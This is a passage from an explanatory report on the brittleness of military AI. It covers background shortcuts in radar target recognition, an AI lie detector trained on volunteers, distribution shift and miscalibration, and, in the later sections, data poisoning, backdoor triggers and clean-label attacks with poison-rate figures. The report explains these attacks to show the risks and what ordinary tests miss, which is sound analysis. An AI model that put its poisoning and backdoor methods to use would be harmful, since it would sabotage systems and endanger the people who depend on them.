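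A network that uses the background as a shortcut makes more errors when the background changes. Shaya trained a network on ATRNet-STAR images from two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones, where it scored 22.8%. Hiding the background in both training and testing raised the score to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. But networks trained with and without the background had all scored about 95% or more on the scenes they trained on. Most of the drop therefore had some other cause, and removing the shortcut would not have produced a reliable system.

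According to Shaya, researchers warned about MSTAR's shared backgrounds in 2004 and 2005. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, lists the backgrounds among the dataset's major flaws and also calls MSTAR the standard benchmark.

People usually explain shortcut learning with an unverified story in which the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that it had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on Gwern's website, collects many contradictory versions, in which the network learned the weather, the time of day or how the film had been developed. None of them leads back to an original report. The essay traces the story to a probable origin in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk about finding tanks in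 photographs and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Later storytellers presented his suggestion as something the researchers had found.

Another often-cited example is a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. That network did exist, but according to the essay, its developers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. MSTAR is a better example than either because its makers did not intend the flaw and several groups have measured it.

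### A lie detector trained on volunteers

Selection errors can also affect systems that judge people. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances, is trying to modernise the polygraph. The traditional machine records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during questioning. Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* describes plans to measure some of these signals without touching the person and to score them with machine learning. The agency has requested $6.42 million for this in fiscal year 2027 and about $30.3 million in total through 2031. Congress had not approved the request by late September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026).

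*Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026), a Defense News article, draws on declassified slides and official statements about several years of work on AI that detects deception. An unnamed Pentagon official said in July that the models learned mainly from laboratory studies of volunteers, a detail that became public in October.

In laboratory studies, researchers have the advantage of knowing which answers are false, because they can instruct some of the volunteers to lie. But those volunteers risk little, while an honest applicant who fails a polygraph may lose a career. Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has conducted about 1,200 polygraph tests, explained in NPR's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) that the machine detects the body's response to a perceived threat, and that lying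 is only one possible cause. A model trained on data from relaxed volunteers could easily misclassify an honest applicant's fear as deceit.

Recordings of real security interviews would solve that problem but create a worse one, because developers would have no reliable labels. In remarks reported by Qubit, the researcher Marion Oswald warns that nobody knows whether the results of past examinations were correct. If developers used those results as labels, their model might learn to agree with the old examiners almost perfectly, but they still would not know how often it caught a liar. It is hard to see how they could get both reliable labels and realistic conditions.

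Some of the research was even further from a real interview. According to one slide, the Air Force trained an early language model on text from Twitter, Reddit and other sources as part of an effort to detect deception. Farakh Zaman of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research told Defense News that this taught the algorithms slang and everyday vocabulary, and that they needed much more testing before anyone fielded a prototype. That is a normal reason to use such text, but it is less clear how anyone would decide which posts were deceptive, since Reddit posts don't come with that label.

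Another slide listed a goal of interpreting an interviewee's feelings with 75% accuracy. Feelings are a proxy for deception, just as a racing heart is, and a system could reach this goal without detecting any lies. DCSA has also funded research on eye movements. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* says this research would produce a "credibility score".

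Some of this work may no longer matter. After Defense News asked about the criticisms, DCSA replied that its current research does not use generative AI, large language models, voice analysis or facial expression analysis, and that the Air Force was not involved in the active phase. The agency did not address the other AI models in the slides, which are meant to detect "deceptive speech", and it declined to explain why it left out the voice and face analysis. Its budget documents still include AI scoring algorithms. If those algorithms are trained on volunteers, the mismatch between laboratory conditions and real interviews will remain.

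Better data might not help an AI system detect lies. David Markowitz, who studies deception at Michigan State University, told Defense News that there are no reliable cues that a person or an AI could use to detect it. A cracked gear sheds metal into the oil, so better records can improve a model that detects gearbox faults. But if liars and honest people do not differ in anything the sensors measure, no selection of examples will teach a model to tell them apart.

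### Why armed forces cannot simply collect better data

Armed forces need training data on events that they try to prevent, so examples are often scarce. A well-maintained fleet has few gearbox failures, and most armies spend far more time training than fighting. Armed forces also need images of enemy equipment. They can photograph their own tanks at any time, but they can't control when an opponent's new model comes within range of their radar.

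Secrecy makes much of the existing data unavailable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes Laveen Kanal, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the 1960s. He recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so his team could not publish its results. More recently, Shaya notes that details of the MSTAR collection that might explain its matching backgrounds are not public.

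Developers can try to fill the gaps with synthetic data from simulations, which can show any vehicle from any angle, including vehicles that nobody has captured. But simulated radar images differ from real ones, and a network may learn features that exist only in the simulation. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) tries to reduce this problem for networks that train on synthetic images and must recognise vehicles in real ones.

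Training on physical models can also cause problems. Belloni and colleagues compared MSTAR's radar images of real vehicles with laboratory images of model tanks and a model infantry vehicle about 1.5 metres long. Hiding the turret area often made the network fail on the real vehicles, but that area was not always so important on the models, possibly because their turrets were plastic, which reflects radar differently from the metal of real ones. A network trained on the models might therefore ignore a useful part of a real tank. Synthetic data seems most useful for filling known gaps, provided developers keep enough real images to test the result.

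Commercial and public data can give a network general skills before it sees any military examples. In one case that Li and colleagues report, pretraining a network on ordinary photographs raised its accuracy on MSTAR from 55% to 98% and reduced its dependence on clutter, though clutter still accounted for half of the network's decision.

More specialised data did not solve the problem either. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It was as accurate on complete MSTAR images as the network trained on photographs. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 79%, compared with 73% for the other network, so it was better at using the background. Shaya suggests that the earlier training may have taught it a lot about terrain, but has not tested this explanation.

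The Pentagon's own archives are another possible source of training data. *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, The Decoder's account of an MIT Technology Review report, describes a 2026 plan to let companies such as OpenAI or xAI train military versions of their models on classified material. Existing models could read such material to answer a question but did not learn from it. Training would take place in accredited data centres, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. The Pentagon would first test how well the models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

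Training on intelligence archives would make some scarce data available, including surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. But intelligence agencies collect the most information about places and people that already interest them, so their archives have gaps that a developer would have to find. That could be difficult because company staff, who have the most experience of spotting duplicates and bad labels, would see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

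Classified reports can also be wrong, like the one about the Chinese ship. A false report that nobody caught might stay in the archive, where a model would learn from it as if it were true.

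## Why performance falls when conditions change

Better data would not make the hypothetical gearbox model reliable in all conditions. Its developers can only use records of past flights, and the squadron may later move to a hotter country, fly more often or fit new sensors. A brittle model performs much worse after changes like these, and a formal definition of brittleness makes it possible to say how much worse.

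### The gap between two error rates

Let P stand for the conditions that produced the training data and Q for the conditions of use. Each is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as the sensor readings from one gearbox, and y is the correct answer. A loss function ℓ assigns a cost to each answer that the model f gives. In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. The expected error is the average cost:

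R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) drawn from P

R(f, Q) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) drawn from Q

Brittleness gap = R(f, Q) − R(f, P)

A model is brittle if its performance falls by a large amount when conditions change. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that performance often falls rapidly, and that variations a person would expect to be irrelevant can cause the drop.

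Developers can estimate R(f, P) from the records they held back for testing. To estimate R(f, Q), they need labelled records from the conditions of use, which they usually don't have before deployment. Researchers get around this by choosing two datasets that differ in a known way. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes EarthShift, a benchmark that does this for satellite images, with pairs of datasets from different regions, sensors, periods or sources.

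The whole gap is not always the model's fault, because some conditions are harder for anyone. If g is the best model that anybody could build for the conditions Q, the gap splits into two parts:

R(f, Q) − R(f, P) = [R(f, Q) − R(g, Q)] + [R(g, Q) − R(f, P)]

Better data or training could remove the part of the drop in the first bracket. The second bracket measures how much harder the new conditions inherently are. For example, fog that hides a truck from every camera adds to the second bracket, and more training won't help. A drop in a published score usually includes both.

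### The same gearbox model in the desert

In the invented test set, the model caught 92% of the faults at temperate bases and 52% of those at desert bases. Only 5% of the faults came from deserts, so the pooled detection rate was 90%. Suppose much of the fleet then deploys to a desert, and 60% of all records and faults now come from there. Of every 100 faults, the model catches

0.40 × 92 + 0.60 × 52 = 36.8 + 31.2 = 68.

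Of every 100 faulty gearboxes, the model now misses 32, up from 10. Its parameters have not changed, and it is exactly as good at each kind of base as it was before. Its test report is still accurate for the mix of bases that produced it. For faulty gearboxes alone, R(f, P) is 0.10 and R(f, Q) is 0.32, a gap of 22 percentage points.

If a share s of faults comes from deserts, the detection rate is 92% − 40% × s. Each ten-percentage-point rise in s therefore adds four missed faults per 100. To calculate this before the deployment, an officer needs both rates, not just the pooled 90%. The officer must also assume that the new desert is like the old one. If its dust is finer or its airfields are higher, the 52% desert rate may no longer hold.

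### Inputs, outcomes and meanings

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The joint probability of an input and its correct answer factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. A new sensor or a new climate can cause it, and so can water on a lens. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the Pentagon's Project Maven, says that ocean spray on a drone boat's camera could interrupt an algorithm's tracking of a ship, even though the ship itself had not changed. A model can fail under covariate shift because training fitted the rule linking inputs to answers only where there was data. If every training record has an oil temperature between 60 and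 90 degrees, the model has to extrapolate at 110 degrees, with no data to show whether the pattern it learned still holds there.

In label shift, the frequency of outcomes p(y) changes, but faulty and healthy gearboxes each produce the same kinds of sensor readings as before. Suppose 3% of the 10,000 hypothetical gearboxes develop faults each year at wartime tempo, instead of 1%. The model still catches 90% of the faults and flags 5% of the healthy gearboxes, but it misses 30 faulty gearboxes a year instead of 10.

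This barely changes the simplest loss function, which counts all errors equally. Most of the model's errors are false alarms, so its overall error rate only rises from 5.05% to 5.15%. If the developers weight a missed fault 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the average loss per gearbox rises from about 0.15 to 0.35. Whether a dangerous change meets the formal definition therefore depends on whether the developers have weighted the errors sensibly.

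Label shift also makes a model's probabilities wrong. Suppose the model correctly gave a gearbox a 10% chance of a fault when the base rate was 1%. At a base rate of 3%, the odds for the same readings are about three times as high, and the chance is about 25%. This is easy to correct if somebody knows the new base rate, but nobody knows it in the first weeks of a war.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose an intelligence model has learned that fuel trucks gathering near a border usually precede an attack. If the enemy starts sending the trucks as decoys, the images will look the same as before. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a related example. A system that developers reward for decisions consistent with existing doctrine may do badly against irregular tactics, which are by definition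 hard to anticipate in training data.

Enemies can change their habits quickly. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, who has often visited Ukraine during the war, told Michigan Public (2025) that drone warfare there typically evolves every three to four months. A model that took a year to build and approve could miss several of these changes by the time it is first used.

In practice, conditions rarely change one at a time. A squadron that goes to war flies more, in a new place, and against an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable.

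### Measured drops

The clearest recent measurements come from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types that Shaya later used. Its experiments changed one condition at a time between training and testing. The table gives the results for SARATR-X, the network first trained on other radar images. Bands are ranges of radar frequency, and polarisation is the orientation of the radar waves.

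| Change between training and test | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (all conditions in both) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| X band to Ku band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| One polarisation to three others | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Depression angle of 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 24,361 | 39.9% |
| One sixth of viewing directions to the rest | 18,636 | 26.4% |
| Sandstone and bare soil to city, factory and woodland | 19,584 | 19.5% |

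The network had far fewer training images in the later tests, but that is unlikely to explain the low scores. In another of the paper's experiments, which kept the conditions similar, SARATR-X scored 85.2% with only 18,071 training images for 50 vehicle types instead of 40. The tests with a new band and new polarisations also used small training sets and still gave high scores. The scores depended on which condition changed. Shaya's own network did about as badly when it moved from simple to cluttered scenes.

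In woodland, SARATR-X identified 2.7% of the vehicles, barely above the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 types. Trees hide vehicles from radar, so some of this loss belongs in the second bracket of the formula. But HDANet, a network whose training includes separating the vehicle from its background, scored 27.6% on the same images. The images therefore contained usable evidence that SARATR-X missed.

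SARATR-X ranked first of ten methods when conditions stayed the same but fifth when the scenes changed. A buyer could not have predicted this drop from ordinary test scores.

Evidence about systems in service is much less exact. Manson told The Wire China that Project Maven's algorithms had come to work well enough in deserts but could recognise almost nothing in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy there fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. Detection scores there fell to between 10% and 30%.

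These figures come from a journalist's interviews, without sample sizes or a definition of accuracy. Manson says that the Maven team itself had trouble working out how to measure accuracy. The direction of the change is still believable, because the radar experiments would lead us to expect it. Official statements also fit part of her account. C4ISRNET's *Geospatial intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* (2023) reports that the agency in charge of Maven's algorithms had used scenarios from the war in Ukraine to improve them.

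That improvement came from retraining. According to Manson, the scores began to recover after the Americans redirected satellites, collected pictures of Russian tanks and had the vendors retrain their algorithms. C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018) reported that Maven staff had already learned in Africa and the Middle East that retraining was critical. The damage from a shift can therefore be temporary, but the retraining took time, and a force that relies on such algorithms may need them most in the opening days of a war.

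Weather can have a similar effect even when a system isn't moved. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Air Force Times article gives no figure for analysts in the same conditions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop was due to brittleness and how much to poor visibility itself. The figures are also at least two years old, and Maven has changed since.

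### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A drop in accuracy is less dangerous when the model's confidence drops too, because analysts can then check the low-confidence answers. In December 2021 an American general described a case where confidence did not drop with accuracy. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried the story in its daily news digest, and Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives the fullest account.

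Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program that first used data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but assigned 90% confidence to its answers. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

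The story has been popular ever since, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so Simpson's account doesn't show which change caused the poor performance. He gave no sample size and no accuracy for the original conditions. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test. An anecdote about an experimental program from five years ago is weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. Later research has confirmed the part about overconfidence.

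It arises from the way most classifiers produce a percentage. For each answer k on its list, the network computes a raw score z, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of answer k = exp(z of k) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all answers

Suppose a network classifies images as "tank", "truck" or "launcher", and one image gets raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. The formula then gives "tank" a confidence of about 94%. If a tractor produces the same scores, the network will label it "tank" with the same confidence, because the formula doesn't measure how far an image is from the training data. Unfamiliar inputs can even raise the confidence. If an unusually bright image doubles all three scores, the confidence for "tank" rises to 99.7%.

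A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In symbols, Pr(Y = y | p̂(x) = p) = p for every confidence level p, where p̂(x) is the confidence that the model gives to answer y. Calibration holds only on average. If 1% of gearboxes have a fault, a model that gives every gearbox a 1% chance of a fault is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the faulty ones. A model calibrated under P may also have badly wrong confidence levels under Q.

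The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, one groups a model's answers by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. Zero means perfect calibration. If Simpson's two figures describe the same answers, his program's error was about 0.65.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested how calibration changes as image quality falls. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and left the encoders themselves unchanged. Some of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, and most of the others from ordinary photographs. The researchers then degraded the test images in three ways, including simulated cloud, with increasing severity.

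Every encoder lost accuracy under cloud. On the two datasets where all of them received the same colour images, calibration error on clean pictures was about 0.02 for both the encoders trained on satellite images and the general ones. At the third level of cloud, it was 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the general ones. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%. Cloud that thick may leave little for any model to recognise, so low accuracy alone does not show that the models are flawed. But a calibrated model would have reported low confidence, and these remained overconfident. Even when the models could abstain at low confidence, they hardly ever did so under the heaviest cloud.

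The satellite-trained encoders may have done worse because their internal numbers changed less as the cloud thickened, although they lost just as much useful information. The classifier therefore received numbers that still looked normal.

Two common remedies did not counteract the loss of calibration. One is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to lower its confidence, and the other is averaging several separately trained networks. A third method roughly halved the calibration error in severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Few buyers would have learned this from published results. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on large satellite-image models and found that none reported a calibration measure.

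All of these datasets are civilian and the clouds are simulated, so the exact numbers would differ for a military system, but its performance would fall for the same reason.

A separate program can monitor for unfamiliar inputs and raise an alarm, which makes silent failure less likely. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared tools of this kind. Tools that examined a whole window of data at once were generally slower but detected shifts better than those that judged each sample separately, whose detection was only modest. Slow detection may be acceptable for a maintenance model, where there are days to respond, but it is less useful for a drone, where there are only seconds. Tools that examine only inputs also cannot detect a change that leaves those inputs looking the same, such as when familiar-looking fuel trucks are now used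 as decoys.

### Whether large models have cured brittleness

Much of this evidence concerns fairly specialised networks, and larger general-purpose models might do better. When a unit moves between snow, jungle and desert, the terrain will not be new to a model whose training data includes all three.

Broader training helps with some shifts. *ATRNet-STAR* also tested HiViT, which has the same architecture as SARATR-X but not its radar pretraining. With the pretraining, scores rose from 70.7% to 89.2% on an unfamiliar radar band and from 67.1% to 84.6% on unfamiliar polarisations. The benefit was much smaller on the hardest shifts, where scores rose from 15.8% to 19.5% for unfamiliar scenes and from 22.8% to 26.4% for unfamiliar viewing directions.

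SARATR-X's radar pretraining was tiny by the standards of a commercial model, but more pretraining might not make such models more stable. Lehmann and colleagues found that even encoders built for satellite images, and promised to work across many regions and sensors, were no more stable than encoders trained on everyday photographs. Developers also cannot simply rely on the many photographs online. Radar images depend on how surfaces reflect radio waves, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) warns that features learned from optical images may not capture this, which can limit how well a network adapts to new targets and sensors.

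None of these studies tested the largest commercial models, so they don't show how well such a model would recognise a truck on a snowy road. It would probably do better than Maven's early algorithms, because the internet has many images of trucks and snow. Its performance is more doubtful on inputs that the internet does not contain, such as a classified sensor's readings of a new enemy vehicle. Making the model bigger does not remove the reasons that military data is missing.

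Algorithms can still perform poorly when trained on more data of the right kind. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships and train algorithms on them. Manson says one algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want despite an enormous amount of data.

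Developers can also make a broadly trained model narrower by accident. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a system trained on data from many climates but tested only in temperate Europe. Each time the developers adjust it to improve its European results, they risk making it worse elsewhere. It could then fail in the tropics even though its training data included them. The example is hypothetical and the effect was not measured, but any developer who repeatedly tunes a model against one test runs the same risk.

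Language models are harder to judge. They have one advantage when the meaning of a signal changes, because an analyst can describe the enemy's new habit in the prompt without retraining the model. But the analyst has to know about the habit first, and new tactics surprise human planners too.

Public evidence does not establish whether military planning tools perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. In an Air Force exercise described by Breaking Defense (2025), AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that algorithms in the same series of exercises could propose bad or nonsensical options. Unfamiliar conditions might have caused those errors, but so might hallucination or a badly written request. To measure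 brittleness, the Air Force would have to give the same tools familiar and unfamiliar scenarios of equal difficulty and compare the results.

### How using a model changes its future data

Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready at deployment can later become unready, for example when somebody retrains it on new data. Using a model can itself cause this, because people act on its output and their actions determine what the next records contain.

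Suppose the squadron in the invented example is short of time, so its mechanics replace every flagged gearbox and send it away without opening it. In the first year they replace 585 gearboxes, 90 of them faulty. Nobody records what was wrong with those 90, and none of them fails in service. The squadron learns the outcome only for the 9,415 gearboxes that the model passed, ten of which turn out to be faulty.

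If the developers retrain the model on that year's outcomes, they will introduce two errors. Faults will seem to affect about 0.1% of gearboxes instead of 1%. Worse, the records will no longer link failure to its clearest warning sign, a lot of metal in the oil, because mechanics removed the gearboxes with that sign before they could fail. The new model may give that measurement less weight and pass gearboxes that the old one would have flagged.

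The test score might not reveal the problem. If the developers take their test records from the same year, those records have the same gap, and the new model could score well on them. Keeping the older records in the training data would reduce the problem, but would also include conditions that no longer apply. Opening the replaced gearboxes would recover most of the missing labels, but the developers still would not know how long each gearbox would have lasted unless somebody ran a few of them to failure on a test stand.

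Other systems could produce the same kind of loop. If analysts send drones mainly to places where a model has already found vehicles, their archive will fill with pictures of those places, and a model retrained on it will become less suited to other places. The Defense Logistics Agency's planners use predicted delivery times to decide how much stock to hold. A wrong prediction could change when they place orders, and those orders become part of the purchasing history for the next model. Only a system's operators could measure how strong these loops are in practice.

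In combat, the enemy also changes the conditions. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. Armies camouflaged their vehicles long before AI, but software that finds uncovered vehicles gives them another reason to do it. The better the software works, the sooner vehicles on the battlefield stop looking like the ones in its training data.

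## How poisoned data changes what a model does

An enemy who can change some of a model's training data can influence what the model learns, rather than only responding to the finished model, for example by camouflaging vehicles. Researchers have studied this kind of attack, called data poisoning, since the mid-2000s, first in cybersecurity, then mostly in image classifiers and recently in language models. Nearly all the measurements come from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models.

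### Two problems, one inside the other

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write poisoning as a pair of optimisation problems. In slightly simplified notation:

choose Dₚ from Δ to maximise L(V, θ\*)

where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ Dₚ, θ)

D is the unpoisoned training data, Dₚ is the poisoned part, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. θ stands for the model's parameters, V is a set of clean examples, and L is the loss, which measures the model's average error. The second line describes ordinary training, in which the developer finds the parameters that best fit all the data, D and Dₚ together. The developer does this correctly but doesn't know about the attack. The first line describes the attacker, who chooses the poisoned examples so that the trained model does as badly as possible on V.

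Suppose a model has a single parameter, a threshold for the amount of metal in a gearbox's oil, and flags every gearbox above it. In the original training records (all figures here are invented), every gearbox above 50 units is faulty and every one below is healthy, so training sets the threshold at 50. Forty of the faulty gearboxes lie between 50 and 70. If a saboteur adds 30 records in that range with the label "healthy", a threshold of 50 misclassifies those 30, but a threshold of 70 would misclassify the 40 original ones, so training keeps the threshold at 50. If the saboteur adds 60 records instead, 70 fits better, and the model will pass faulty gearboxes in that range.

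*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, argues that all data poisoning can be put in this two-level form, and that other methods are shortcuts to a solution. To evaluate a set of poisoned examples, the attacker has to work out what model they would produce. This is manageable for simple models, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. For large neural networks, an exact solution takes far too much computation, so attackers have to approximate.

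### Making a model worse at everything

The formula above describes the crudest goal, general degradation. The simplest method is to mislabel training examples, so the model learns a boundary in the wrong place, like the threshold of 70.

An attacker who wants to degrade a model's general performance usually needs to poison a large share of the training data, because the clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. Cinà and colleagues describe such attacks on deep networks, which assume that the attacker controls a high fraction of the training set, and leave open whether general degradation is a practical threat to these networks. For language models, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the share of training text that was poisoned.

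An ordinary test would reveal general degradation if the test records are clean, because the attacker is trying to lower the model's performance. The developers might still blame the low score on poor data selection. A variant called sponge poisoning makes a model slower instead of less accurate, so a test that measures only accuracy would miss it.

### Errors on chosen cases

A targeted attack aims at particular cases and leaves the rest alone. The outer problem becomes:

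choose Dₚ from Δ to minimise L(V, θ\*) + L(Vₜ, θ\*)

Vₜ contains the chosen cases, paired with the answers the attacker wants. The second term is small when the model gives those answers, and the first is small when it does well on everything else. The developer's acceptance test also measures how well the model does on everything else, so the attacker is trying to pass that test as well as cause the errors.

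The attacker has to control some training data and know roughly which cases to target, but does not need to alter those cases when the model is in use. The target can be a single image or a whole subgroup, although Cinà and colleagues report that one method for subgroups worked on some and not others. The insider who marked one production batch of gearboxes as healthy carried out this type of attack, teaching the model to treat that batch as an exception. A pooled detection rate would hide the effect, much as it hid the poor results in the desert, but testers could find it by checking each batch separately, if they thought to do so and the test labels were accurate.

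### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, every case in Vₜ contains a trigger, a feature the attacker has chosen. The model learns to link the trigger so strongly with one answer that the trigger overrides the rest of the input. Triggers can be ordinary objects, such as the sunglasses and earrings researchers have used to backdoor face-recognition systems. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger for a system that finds objects in video was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training examples contained that scene, while normal detection stayed stable.

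This attacker usually needs to control both part of the training data and whether the trigger appears when the model is in use. A contractor who trains the whole model can plant a backdoor more easily, because the customer never sees what data the contractor actually used.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes two goals for an attacker: the model should perform as expected on normal inputs, and it should have a high attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. Someone who does not know the trigger can measure only performance on normal inputs, so an ordinary test provides almost no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor.

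### Poison that carries the right label

Experts who check every label before training may catch a faulty gearbox marked "healthy." Some attackers therefore leave the labels correct and change the inputs slightly, so that a person looking at one of these examples agrees with its label. But a tiny change to an image can greatly change the numbers that represent it inside a deep network, so the network can learn something from the image that no human sees.

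An attacker can use clean-label poisoning to degrade a model's overall performance, cause targeted errors or plant a backdoor. The attacker needs control over the inputs but not the labels. Some versions work poorly unless the attacker also has detailed knowledge of the network that the developer will use. Neither a label check nor an accuracy test would be likely to reveal a well-made targeted error or backdoor of this kind.

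The amount of poisoned data an attack needs varies widely. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), an attack that altered 30 of 4,921 face photographs succeeded 95.4% of the time. Another method, in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023), had to poison 60% of the images in the target class to achieve a success rate above 50%. Those images were only 0.6% to 3% of all the training images, so a poisoning rate for the whole dataset can look harmless even when most of one class is poisoned.

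### Fifty gearbox records among 50,000

Suppose the hypothetical gearbox model trains on 50,000 records, and a saboteur has supplied 50 of them, or 0.1%. Each of the 50 contains readings from a failing gearbox but is labeled "healthy". All 50 also share a rare pattern in the vibration signal that appears in none of the other records.

A model that ignores the pattern will get these 50 records wrong. Training can remove that error by making the pattern cancel the other warning signs, without worsening the fit on the other 49,950. No honest record contradicts the exception, so the saboteur doesn't have to outnumber the honest records, whereas he did have to when he wanted to move the threshold.

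The developers then test the model on 1,000 faulty gearboxes, none of which shows the pattern. The model catches 900 of them, as many as an unpoisoned model would.

Say the poisoned model catches only 5% of the faulty gearboxes that do show the pattern. If a share q of all faults shows it, the detection rate is

90% × (1 − q) + 5% × q = 90% − 85% × q.

In the test q was zero. If the pattern later appears in 20 of a year's 100 faults, the rate drops to 73%, and 27 faulty gearboxes fly instead of ten. The arithmetic is the same as for the move to the desert, but a saboteur who can produce the pattern controls q and can keep it at zero until a war starts. Even if ten of the 1,000 faulty test gearboxes had shown the pattern and been labelled correctly, the score would have been about 89%, a drop that chance could easily explain.

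The invented numbers are close to those of a real experiment. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs, and trained six types of network on it.

| Network | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 50 poisoned images | Attack success, 50 images | Attack success, 100 images | Attack success, 500 images |
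|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| ResNet34 | 94.6% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 66.5% | 91.8% |
| ResNet18 | 93.9% | 94.0% | 1.5% | 72.3% | 99.4% |
| ResNet50 | 94.1% | 94.5% | 53.6% | 87.9% | 99.3% |
| WideResNet34 | 95.3% | 95.7% | 84.9% | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.7% | 94.9% | 87.0% | 95.8% | 98.7% |

Fifty poisoned images had almost no effect on three of the networks but gave the attacker control of two others most of the time. With 500 images, the attack worked on all six. In the runs with 50 images, clean accuracy changed by no more than about 0.4 points, usually upward. So 50 records might or might not be enough to poison a real gearbox model, and the developers could not tell which from its ordinary test score.

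Much less is known about poisoning sensor readings over time, which are what a gearbox model uses. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024) described research on backdoors in such data as being at an early stage. According to *TimeGuard* (2026), most of it has concerned models that classify physiological or activity signals, and the first attack on a forecasting model dates from 2024. *TimeGuard* also criticises a later attack for assuming that the attacker controls every input variable, when these usually come from several sources. That objection would apply to many gearboxes too, because vibration, temperature and oil readings come from different instruments and a saboteur might be able to alter only one of them. Backdoors in sensor models are clearly possible, but nobody can yet say how many poisoned maintenance records it would take to create one.

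### The 250-document study

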